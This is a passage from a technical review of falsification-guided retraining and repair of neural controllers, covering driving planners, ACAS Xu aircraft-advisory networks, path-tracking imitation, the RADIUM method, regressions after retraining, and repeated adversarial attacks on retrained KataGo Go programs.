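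Stopping also does well in other tests. When Seyam and colleagues relabelled the scripted scenes so that the correct answer was always to brake as hard as possible, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 33.1%, close to the 30.8% it reached with their escape labels. They explain that stopping usually prevents the crash when there is one attacker and no cross traffic. A benchmark that counts only collisions in such scenes can't distinguish a planner that drives skilfully from one that is too ready to stop.

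### Open-loop gains that disappear in closed loop

*CriticalScenes* tested both planners in open loop on 20 held-out attacks and in closed loop on NeuroNCAP:

| Planner | Distance from escape label after 3 s | Open-loop collisions at 3 s | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16.77 → 1.99 m | 9.6% → 3.6% | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.97 → 2.39 m | 10.8% → 7.7% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

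UniAD improved far more on both open-loop measures but hardly at all in closed loop. SparseDrive moved further from the labelled escapes yet had far fewer closed-loop collisions. A planner can avoid a crash with a manoeuvre other than the labelled one, and a good first path doesn't guarantee good decisions after the car has moved.

The near-miss data led to a similar contradiction in Seyam and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning on this data gave DiffusionDrive its lowest open-loop collision rate on Challenger's scenes, 0.63% compared with 1.67% originally, but left it with a 38.8% collision rate in closed loop. Challenger's attackers are meant to miss the recorded car, so the correct path in the open-loop test is to carry on as if they weren't there. Training on such data rewards a planner for not reacting, which is dangerous when an attacker is on a collision course.

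### Attacking the fine-tuned planner again

During training, CAT and *From Attacks to Curricula* repeatedly search for new attacks as the policy changes. *From Attacks to Curricula* doesn't say whether its final test used new attacks on each trained policy. Seyam, Theocharous and Ruan and their colleagues don't report testing their fine-tuned planners with new attacks.

NeuroNCAP's scenes don't depend on where the original planner failed, so the drops measured on them avoid the selection effect of replaying old failures. *ScenePilot* kept the ten most dangerous runs per route against the original controller and drew its test scenes from several generators' output, so its starting rate of 85.4% is partly due to how the scenes were chosen.

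Choosing the best version of a network can also introduce selection bias. Ruan and colleagues don't mention using separate scenes to make this choice. In *CriticalScenes*, SparseDrive's closed-loop results peaked after two of five passes through the training data, and Theocharous and colleagues reported that version. If they chose it using NeuroNCAP itself, the reported 28.2% is probably slightly too low.

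Attacking Seyam and colleagues' fine-tuned planners again would take fairly little compute. Fine-tuning changed only the planning head, so they could copy the new head into the stand-in and probably keep the adapter. At the original rate, another 50 scenes would take about 100 GPU-hours per planner. Comparing the number of these scenes in which the fine-tuned SparseDrive crashed with the earlier 32 of 50 would show whether the planner had become harder to attack or had only learned to handle the first set of attacks.

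## Repeating search and retraining for neural controllers

Retraining changes where a controller fails, so a team that repeats the loop has to search each new version again. The team also needs a stopping rule, which determines what it knows about the final controller. It can stop when a falsifier finds no failures within a fixed budget, when a verifier proves that the network satisfies a property, or after a set number of rounds.

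### Labels for the states a controller reaches

In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (2019), Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan used a model-predictive controller to supply the correct actions, which the record of a failed run lacks. At each step, the controller uses the vehicle's equations of motion to find the sequence of commands that minimizes a cost function over the next few steps, applies the first command, and plans again. Their cost function combined the distance to a point further along the path with the size of the commands. This calculation is slow, so they trained small neural networks to imitate the controller.

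These networks steer a simulated car or quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). The vehicle starts in a given region and must reach a target region while staying within a fixed distance of a reference path. The network receives the vehicle's state directly, so perception errors don't affect it.

Recordings of the teacher's own drives aren't enough to train on, because mistakes compound. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step in familiar states, and its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average. A network that had also learned to recover, and whose error probability stayed at 0.001 in every state, would average 0.1.

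Dataset aggregation (DAgger), an algorithm from 2011, collects the missing examples. It lets the current network drive, asks the teacher what it would have done in each state the network reached, adds these answers to all the earlier data, and retrains the network. The teacher has to give new answers because its original recording doesn't show what to do in those states. If the network has drifted 0.8 m to the left, the correct action is to steer right, but the recording shows a car on the path going straight ahead.

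During data collection in DAgger, either the teacher or the network acts, chosen at random. Clavière and colleagues let only the network act and took new data only from runs that violated the specification. They queried the teacher along each of these runs and kept the states where its command differed enough from the network's. They then added a fixed number of these examples to the old data.

The teacher's cost function does not account for the boundary around the path, and the researchers tuned it by trial and error until it worked well in practice. If the teacher would also cross the boundary from a given state, its labels for that state would train the network to do the same.

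A boundary around a path is also strict for an imitator. A network that takes a wider curve but settles at the target sooner than its teacher would fail. With a temporal-logic formula such as "settle near the target within ten seconds and never overshoot by more than 2 m", the falsifier would accept that run, and the network could outperform its teacher in some respects.

### Stopping when the falsifier finds nothing

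The falsifier in the 2019 study combines random starts with gradient descent. It simulates a run, finds the moment when the vehicle comes closest to crossing the boundary, and calculates how a change in the starting state would move the vehicle at that moment. If K is the matrix of these effects and d is the direction towards the boundary, the start x₀ moves by a step of length δ:

x₀ ← x₀ + δ · Kᵀd / ‖Kᵀd‖.

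Suppose moving the starting position by 0.1 m brings the vehicle 0.05 m closer to the boundary at the critical moment. If the margin is 0.2 m, a shift of about 0.4 m should produce a violation. The search restarts from a new random point once it finds a violation or reaches a fixed number of steps.

For each vehicle, Clavière and colleagues tested 25 cases, made up of five pairs of start and target regions with five random paths each. They allowed at most 25 rounds:

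| | Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training examples | 200 | 100 |
| Examples added per round | 100 | 50 |
| Cases that ended with no counterexample found | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Median rounds in those cases | 2.5 | 2 |
| Most rounds in those cases | 21 | 5 |

Most of the cases that didn't finish probably had too small a network. Network sizes were chosen at random, which makes the comparison fairly free of confounding. All 16 car networks with at least five neurons in the first layer succeeded, while five of the nine with three or four neurons failed. The car's state consists of four numbers, so a first layer of three neurons may lose information that new data can't restore. The one quadrotor failure came on the path with by far the sharpest curve.

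The 44 successes show only that this falsifier found nothing more. The study also compared search methods on networks saved during training, and those results show how much the verdict depends on the search:

| Search | Runs per network | Car networks with failures found | Quadrotor networks with failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with random starts | 250 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 10 |
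| Random starts only | 250 | 5 of 13 | 0 of 10 |
| Grid of starting states | 256 | 6 of 13 | Not feasible |

A loop that relied on random starts would have accepted all ten quadrotor networks, even though the gradient search found between 7 and 47 counterexamples in each. The gradient search can also miss failures. On one car network it found none, while random starts found two and the grid found one, so a loop that relied on the gradient search would have accepted that network.

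Random testing still gives an estimate of how often the networks fail, which the gradient search doesn't. The 2,500 random quadrotor runs without a failure imply that those networks failed on fewer than about 0.12% of random starts on average. The study gives no such figure for the 44 final networks.

### Continuing until a verifier proves the property

Counterexample-guided repair replaces the falsifier's verdict with a proof. Let X be the set of inputs that a property covers, and let f be a function that is negative exactly when the network's output violates the property. Boetius and colleagues define the repair problem as

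minimise J(w) subject to f(net_w(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where w stands for the network's weights and J measures the loss of performance on the intended task. X contains infinitely many inputs, so the algorithm works with a growing list of counterexamples:

1. Minimise J(w) subject to f(net_w(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far.
2. Have a verifier find the input in X with the smallest value of f.
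3. If that value is zero or more, stop. Otherwise, add the input to the list and return to step 1.

If the loop stops, the network satisfies the property, because the last check covered all of X. The repaired network would also have the lowest possible J if step 1 always found the true minimum, since the list imposes fewer constraints than the full problem. Training usually finds only a local minimum, so in practice the repair may reduce performance more than necessary.

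There is also no general guarantee that the loop stops. Boetius and colleagues left open whether it does when inputs are bounded, as they are in the usual aircraft benchmark. In their experiments, finding the worst violation in step 2 often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took so long that the repair was usually slower overall. Falsifiers could make repair considerably faster.

### Repairing ACAS Xu networks

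That benchmark is a neural version of ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks. The previous advisory and the time until the planes lose vertical separation determine which network the system uses. Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both planes, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

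Researchers test repairs against ten safety properties. One applies when an intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and much slower than the plane itself, and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. For this property, the function f is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 0.30 and the others score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, f is −0.05 and the network violates the property.

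Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, combine cheap searches with a final proof. In each round, a global optimiser looks for a counterexample to each property. The tool then continues training from the existing weights with the loss

L(w) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −f(net_w(xᵢ))),

where L is the original training loss and μᵢ is the penalty weight for counterexample i. In the example, the violation adds 0.05μ to the loss, and this term disappears once the network gets the input right. Because the penalty stands outside the average training error, the other examples don't dilute it. The tool also updates its weight as training proceeds.

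The verifier runs only after the optimiser finds no more counterexamples. If the verifier finds one that the optimiser missed, repair resumes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues say the verifier typically runs just once, which matters because exact verification quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. They report that their tool repaired more networks than comparable methods while preserving accuracy. According to *PolarNet*, more recent work on controllers with a proof of stability also searches for counterexamples during training using little compute.

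Other tools prove the property on parts of the input space. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) divides the inputs covered by a property into partitions and repairs each one that contains violations. On 36 ACAS Xu networks, it repaired 98.46% of these partitions. The share of fully repaired networks could be much lower, because a network with even one unrepaired partition still violates the property. If a network had 20 such partitions and each repair succeeded independently, the chance of at least one repair failing would be 27%.

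*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repaired one ACAS Xu network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. A slice might fix both speeds and the intruder's heading and let its distance and direction vary. Within a slice, the network divides the inputs into polygons, and its outputs change linearly across each one. If the margin f is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at the corners of a triangle, it can't be below 0.1 anywhere inside, so checking the corners proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

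The repair succeeded on all ten slices. The test for drawdown, the term repair studies use for loss of performance, used 5,466 random points that the original network had classified correctly. The repaired network also classified all of them correctly, so under the same sampling, the repair probably introduces errors on fewer than 0.055% of such points. Ordinary fine-tuning introduced new errors and did not fix every point in its finite training set.

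However, these slices have zero volume in a five-dimensional input space, so the proof does not cover an intruder that flies one foot per second faster than the slice assumes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues note that for networks of this size, the method handles only two-dimensional regions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) therefore compared its own tool with this method on a simpler system with three inputs, where both fixed every faulty region they were given.

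### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows only that the stated property holds, and that property can be weaker than it seems. Suppose retraining lowers the score for "clear of conflict" from 0.30 to 0.24 in the earlier example. The property now holds, because another advisory has the highest score. But the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, which is still 0.10, so it still tells the plane to turn away from a slow aircraft 17 km away.

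These properties also concern one network's response to one input. In flight, the plane moves after each advisory, the inputs change, and the system may switch to another of the 45 networks. Every network could satisfy its properties and the system could still alternate between left and right turns. The proofs also assume correct inputs, so they don't cover errors in the intruder's measured position. A team would still need to simulate encounters before and after the repair to find out whether it made near mid-air collisions less common.

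Trainify, a reinforcement learning framework, includes the vehicle's motion in the proof. It divides the possible states into boxes, trains a network that takes the same action everywhere in a box, and tries to verify the resulting system. If verification fails, it uses the counterexample to split boxes into smaller ones and trains again.

Splitting boxes can fix failures that retraining alone can't. If one box runs from 1 m left of the centreline to 1 m right of it, the controller has to steer the same way on both sides, however long it trains. Kresse and colleagues' repair procedure keeps its cells fixed and changes only their actions, so it can stop without finding a solution in such cases. But with splitting, the number of boxes can grow quickly when the state has many dimensions.

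### Repairing against a population of failures

A verifier needs a network and an environment simple enough to analyse, which usually rules out a controller that works from camera images. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) instead maintains a population of varied failures and a population of candidate controllers, and updates each against the other. It builds on *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023).

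Let θ be the controller's weights, x the conditions, such as wind or another car's movements, and C(θ, x) the cost of the resulting run. A run fails if its cost exceeds C*. In the simplified form that *RADIUM* uses for its theory, the method draws failures for a given controller from

p(x | θ) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(−max(0, C* − C(θ, x))),

where p₀(x) is the probability of the conditions in operation. Conditions that lead to a safe run rarely appear in the sample. Once a run fails, extra severity makes no difference, so failures appear in proportion to how likely they are.

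For a given set of failures x₁, …, xₙ, the method draws controllers from

p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p₀(θ) · exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, C(θ, xᵢ) − C*)).

Here p₀(θ) favours weights close to the original ones. Searching for the most probable controller is therefore the same as ordinary retraining on these failures with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

The 2023 version has no threshold. It draws failures in proportion to p₀(x) · exp(C(θ, x)), which gives much more weight to severe ones. Suppose a run fails if its cost exceeds 10:

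| Conditions | Probability in operation | Cost | Share of sample, 2023 version | Share of sample, *RADIUM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 2 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Gusts | 9% | 10.5 | 21% | 90% |
| Storm | 1% | 14 | 79% | 10% |

The 2023 version mostly returns storms, although gusts cause nine times as many failures in operation. Its mix of failures also depends on the units of cost, so doubling every cost would raise the share of storms further. The smoothed formula used in *RADIUM*'s experiments gives severe failures slightly more weight and would produce about 83% gusts and 17% storms.

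Each round draws new controllers against the current failures, then new failures against the current controllers. The gradient-based version of *RADIUM* draws both by taking a step towards higher probability, adding random noise, and accepting or rejecting the result. The noise helps keep the search from getting stuck on a single type of failure. The method also gradually increases the influence of cost, so it draws ordinary conditions at the start (90% of them calm in the example) and shifts towards failures in later rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop returns the best controller and the failures that remain difficult for it.

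Those remaining failures are useful only if they reflect how the controller performs. Dawson and Fan checked this by comparing each method's final set of predicted failures with the controller's performance in 100,000 random conditions. On a drone formation and a power grid, two other methods seemed to repair every failure they predicted, but the random conditions revealed many more. One method trained on a fixed set of random conditions, and the other alternated between finding the worst failure and fixing it. Only the sampling method accurately predicted the worst results in the random test.

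However, training on random conditions sometimes gave a lower average cost. Dawson and Fan suggest mixing random conditions with predicted failures. This fits the TaxiNet results, where broad coverage helped more than targeted images.

### From simulation to a small race car

*RADIUM* adds controllers that use camera images. Dawson and colleagues built a simulator that calculates gradients, which show how a change in the scene affects the image and then the controller's action. These gradients are unreliable when one object hides another. On the camera tasks, an existing gradient-based method did no better than one without gradients. *RADIUM* still achieved low failure rates, which Dawson and colleagues credit to the accept-or-reject step, because it can discard a large move in a bad direction.

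They then tested the method on a car at one-tenth scale that drives in traffic using a depth camera. A neural network steers and accelerates alongside two conventional controllers, one that follows a planned path and one that tries to avoid hitting the car ahead. The repair changed the network and the planned path. The test conditions came from the ordinary distribution, so neither controller's past failures influenced them:

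| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs of the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

In simulation, the improvement is more than five standard errors, so chance in the test runs can't explain it. On the real car, failures fell from five to one. If both controllers were equally safe, a result at least this favourable to the repaired one would occur about 9% of the time. The car test supports the simulated result but is too small to establish a fivefold improvement.

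The original controller also failed far more often on the real car than in simulation. If its true failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures would occur in about one in 700 sets of 20 runs. The simulator therefore seems to have lacked much of what makes the real task hard, even though the repair carried over to the car.

Some of the improvement may come from the repaired controller attempting fewer overtakes. In simulation, the task is to overtake two other vehicles, and in one example the repaired controller avoids a risky overtaking manoeuvre. That may be the right decision in the conditions shown, but the failure rate doesn't distinguish a car that overtakes safely from one that stays behind. The study doesn't report how often each controller completed the manoeuvre.

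The 2023 paper includes hardware demonstrations but reports no failure rates for them. In one, a robot arm knocked over a bottle while pushing it, but after the repair the bottle stayed upright as the arm pushed it.

### Predicting failures without a simulator

Building an accurate simulator for a camera-based robot in a new environment can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tries to predict where a robot's policy will fail using only runs in ordinary conditions. It edits the camera images from those runs to show a change such as different lighting, then uses an anomaly detector to estimate how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. Developers can then collect new demonstrations in the conditions with the worst predicted performance and retrain the policy on them.

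The detector's threshold comes from conformal prediction, which limits the share of ordinary images the detector wrongly flags. If it flags 5% of ordinary images, 8% of images with a new tablecloth and 60% of images in dim light, the team would collect demonstrations in dim light first.

The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch every failure. A policy may drop an object that has moved only slightly in an otherwise familiar image, and it may handle an unfamiliar background well. The team therefore needs to test on the real robot, both to check the predictions and to measure the retrained policy. The tests should include conditions where the policy is predicted to do well, because a team that tests only in dim light wouldn't notice if the robot had become worse in daylight.

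## New failures after retraining

A lower failure rate doesn't show how many scenarios a retrained system has started to fail. Suppose engineers run the old and retrained systems on the same 1,000 scenarios, and the number of failures falls from 100 to 60. Retraining may have fixed 40 scenarios and broken none, or fixed all 100 and broken 60 others. Comparing the results scenario by scenario gives the answer:

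| | Retrained system passes | Retrained system fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system passes | 870 | 30 (new failures) | 900 |
| Old system fails | 70 (fixed) | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

In this case retraining fixed 70 of the 100 failing scenarios and broke 30 that had passed, so half of the 60 failures after retraining are new. These counts don't measure severity. If the plane drifted 2 m off the centreline in the 70 fixed scenarios but leaves the runway in the 30 new failures, the retrained system may be more dangerous despite its lower failure rate.

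McNemar's test checks whether the net improvement could be due to chance. It uses only the scenarios on which the two systems differ. If both systems were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix. With b fixed and c broken scenarios, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (70 − 30)/√100 = 4.

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But the result would also be significant in the retrained system's favour if it had fixed 40 scenarios and broken none, so engineers need to report b and c as well. The 95% interval for the 30 new failures is about 2% to 4% of scenarios.

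Randomness in the runs can create apparent new failures and fixes. A scenario that fails 30% of the time on both systems has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of passing on the old system and failing on the retrained one. Engineers can run the old system twice on all 1,000 scenarios to see how many results change without retraining.

### How often updates break working cases

Software engineers call the loss of working behaviour after an update a regression. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured regressions in image classifiers. Their term for an image that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. The table shows three updates on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The last column follows from the other three:

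| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |

Training the same network again on the same images left the error rate almost unchanged, but the second network was wrong on 6.44% of the test images where the first had been right, measured as a share of the whole test set. If the two networks had made their errors independently, this figure would have been about 21%, so they made many of the same errors.

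Of the three changes, doubling the training images is the most similar to adding counterexamples. It made the model wrong on about four images it had previously got right for every nine it corrected. The larger network made new errors on 4.89% of images, which is more than its net gain of 4.39 points.

Starting from the old network's weights didn't prevent negative flips either. The flips were also hard to predict. Images that flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many that didn't flip.

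These rates don't apply directly to vehicles, which can often recover from a single wrong estimate. But they show that a retrained network can fail on cases the earlier network handled correctly, even if the new training data is no different from the old.

Later studies extend the measure. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies it to active learning, in which the current model helps choose its next training examples, much as a falsifier does. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also considers losses of robustness, where an update makes a network easier to attack on an input the old network handled safely.

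### Telling the causes apart

When a search of the retrained system finds a failure, engineers should run the old system on the same scenario. If the old system fails too, the failure existed before retraining and earlier searches missed it. This can easily happen when a guided search concentrates on one weakness. For example, a search of the old taxiing system might keep finding failures caused by shadows. After retraining fixes those, the search would move on to wet runways, where both systems fail. Counting the wet-runway failures as regressions would make retraining look harmful when it only failed to fix them.

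If the old system passes, forgetting is one possible cause. Training may have changed weights that the network needed for situations that make up a smaller share of the new data than of the old. Engineers can check by running both networks on the images recorded during the old system's successful run. If the retrained network's estimates are worse on those images, it has lost an ability the old one had. Retraining with similar examples added back should then remove the failure.

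Including old data in retraining doesn't always prevent forgetting. Seyam and colleagues mixed ordinary driving into all of their fine-tuning data, but SparseDrive's collision rate on ordinary recordings still rose from 0.094% to 0.114% after fine-tuning on recovery scenes, 0.116% on scripted scenes and 0.135% on near misses. It didn't rise after fine-tuning on attacks designed for SparseDrive. Some of the rise may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the added scenes, since the study had no control for that.

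A retrained controller can also fail in states that the old one never reached. Suppose an old planner always waited behind a parked lorry, but the retrained planner pulls out to pass and hits an oncoming car. On images from the old run, the retrained planner's decisions may be as good as before. Engineers can test this by putting the old planner in control just before the crash, with the car already in the other lane. If the old planner crashes too, it couldn't handle oncoming traffic there either, so retraining didn't remove that ability. The remedy is to add the states the new controller reaches to the training data, labelled with correct actions, as dataset aggregation does.

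Over-caution is harder to notice because it may look like an improvement in a test that counts only crashes, as when a policy learns to stop. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) checks for it with harmless twins. The generator makes a dangerous scenario by editing a recorded scene, and the twin is the original scene. A planner that has learned to respond to the danger should drive the twin about as well as it did before retraining.

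The study fine-tuned one copy of a driving network called Diffusion Planner on its original training data plus generated scenarios, and another copy on the original data alone. On 616 dangerous scenarios, the generated data lowered the failure rate from 36.8% to 34.0%. On 559 twins, progress fell by 1.1% of the distance the recorded driver covered, and hard braking did not increase. The planner therefore became only slightly more cautious.

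The gain may be smaller than it looks because the test used only scenarios where the published planner or the comparison copy had failed or come close to the attacker. This biases the test against the comparison copy, as noted in the paper. On scenarios from another generator, the failure rate fell by 1.9 points.

Chance is the remaining explanation. Engineers can estimate its effect by training the network again on the old data with a different random seed and counting the scenarios that the original network passed but the new one fails. If this control produces 25 new failures and retraining on counterexamples produces 30, there is little reason to blame the counterexamples.

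### What the retraining studies measured

The table shows how the main retraining studies looked for new failures. "Total" means a test included scenarios the old system had passed but gave only an overall result. A dash means the main results show no loss.

| Study | New search after retraining | Test that included old successes | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues, car detector | Yes, after each of the first two rounds; abandoned after the third | Original test set, total | Round 3 was less precise than round 2 on the first detector's failures |
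| Jain and colleagues, image networks | Yes, for the classifiers | Ordinary images, total | Detector's score on ordinary images |
| Bronstein and colleagues, driving | No | Random recordings, by difficulty | Leaving the road or route on easy segments |
| Lu and colleagues, driving | No | All driving, total | Distance covered |
| Corso and colleagues, aircraft detection | No | Random encounters, total | – |
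| Fremont and colleagues, taxiing | Yes, for one retrained network | Random runs, by runway position | Rest of the runway; one version's overall pass rate |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, taxiing | Yes, a new map | Map of starting states | Part of the Atlanta runway |
| Zhang and colleagues, driving | Throughout training | Logged scenes, total | – |
| Seyam and colleagues, driving | None reported | Ordinary recordings, total | SparseDrive's distance from the recorded path |
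| Theocharous and colleagues, driving | None reported | NeuroNCAP, total | SparseDrive's results after the second training pass |
| Ruan and colleagues, driving | None reported | Each controller only on its own type of situation | – |
| *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* | None reported | Harmless twins, total | Slight loss of progress |
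| Clavière and colleagues, path tracking | Yes, each round | Only through the new search | – |
| Dawson and colleagues, race car | Yes, each round | 1,000 random runs, total | – |
| *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, aircraft advisories | Proof on ten slices | 5,466 old successes | None of the 5,466 |

Only one of these 15 studies, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, seems to report enough to count new failures, and it tested single outputs of one network, not runs of an aircraft. None seems to give a paired before-and-after count for a complete vehicle. Chakraborty and colleagues came closest. Their maps from before and after retraining can show which starting states became unsafe, but they didn't report how many did.

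Overall failure rates still limit how many scenarios can be new failures. The share of newly broken scenarios can't exceed the retrained system's failure rate, and it must be at least as large as any rise in the failure rate. The repaired race car failed in 0.6% of simulated runs, so at most about 0.6% of scenarios could be new failures. Extra intersection images lowered TaxiNet's pass rate from 82% to 73%, so they must have broken between 9% and 27% of scenarios. The limits are much less informative for the version that reached 86%, where new failures could make up 0% to 14% of scenarios.

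Longer search times, such as those for the car detector, suggest that failures became rarer but don't show whether the remaining ones are new.

### Protecting old behaviour during retraining

Yan and colleagues found that giving more weight to training examples the old network got right did not reliably protect old behaviour. On ImageNet, it lowered the rate of negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On a set of photographs of plants and animals, it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

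Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs, especially where those were correct. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ Σᵢ (α + βcᵢ) · ½‖z_new(xᵢ) − z_old(xᵢ)‖²,

where z is the list of scores a network gives to the possible answers, and cᵢ is 1 if the old network classified image i correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, matching the old scores counts six times as much on old successes as on old errors.

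This lowered the rate of negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Copying the old network only on the examples it had got right lowered the flip rate much less, to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples.

During retraining on counterexamples, the term with α also pulls the network towards its old outputs on those counterexamples, which engineers want to change. The ImageNet results show a similar tradeoff. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network, focal distillation reduced the share of newly wrong images from 4.89% to 2.92%, but it also reduced the share of newly right images from 9.28% to 6.63%. The lost fixes outnumbered the prevented errors. That could still be worthwhile if operators rely on the cases that already work, but for a vehicle it would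 depend on which failures are more dangerous.

Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, both before and after the update, reduced negative flips to 1.70% and lowered the error rate, but the system has to run 16 networks for every image.

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) looks for harmful examples in the training set, such as mislabelled images, and removes their influence. Adding correct counterexamples would leave those harmful examples in place.

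To protect old behaviour, they use elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights:

(N/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(wⱼ − ŵⱼ)².

Here N is the number of training examples, ŵⱼ is the old value of weight j, and Fⱼ estimates how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. The same change incurs a penalty 100 times as large for a weight with F = 10 as for one with F = 0.1. The repair therefore mostly changes weights that have less effect on existing behaviour.

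Their test design would also suit a falsification loop. They used half of the network's failures to find harmful training examples and kept the other half to check whether the repair generalised. They also tested the repaired network on the images that the original had classified correctly, so every error on this set is a negative flip.

Tanno and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs with deliberately wrong labels. They report that removing the examples the method identified produced the largest gain on failures without hurting performance on the old successes. These are small classification tasks, so the results are weak evidence that the method would protect a vehicle controller.

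### Repeated attacks on retrained Go programs

Researchers have used the board game Go to test directly what happens when they keep searching for failures after retraining. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but in 2023 researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateur players could beat the adversary. In its cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

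KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also ran nine rounds of their own in which they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new version.

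The table shows how often the retrained programs lost to new adversaries. A visit is one step of the program's look-ahead search, so more visits make it stronger:

| Retrained program | New adversary | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
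| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The nine rounds of retraining gave partial protection. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten the undefended program in 97% of games, while the separately trained adversary almost always lost to the retrained program. But the last adversary in the series still won often at a much higher search budget, and training it took only 26% as much computation as training the program it beat.

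Forgetting doesn't explain these losses. The final program still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data included games from all of them. The last adversary also beat every earlier version of the program, so those versions already had the weakness it exploited. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research, KataGo's developer similarly points out that the separately trained adversary still uses a cyclic attack.

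The gift attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones and then being unable to recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a qualitatively new exploit, but the weakness may have existed before retraining. Playing the same adversary against a version of KataGo from before the cyclic training would help show whether it did.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A fine-tuned adversary again used a cyclic attack and beat this program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness wasn't specific to convolutional networks. They suggest that the cause may be self-play, in which a program learns mostly from games against itself and may never explore such positions.

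Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend attack methods that need less computation, which would let developers train against many more kinds of attack. No later study seems to have retrained a Go program on a broader set of attacks and then attacked it again.

The Go results show that a network can learn to handle the known examples of a failure mode without learning to handle the failure mode in general. KataGo had to learn each variation of the ring separately, even though the rings in different rounds looked much alike to people and were about equally easy for them to defend against. But a vehicle that fails often under a new search could still have a low failure rate in operation, because shadows and ordinary traffic aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses the way a Go adversary's moves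 are.
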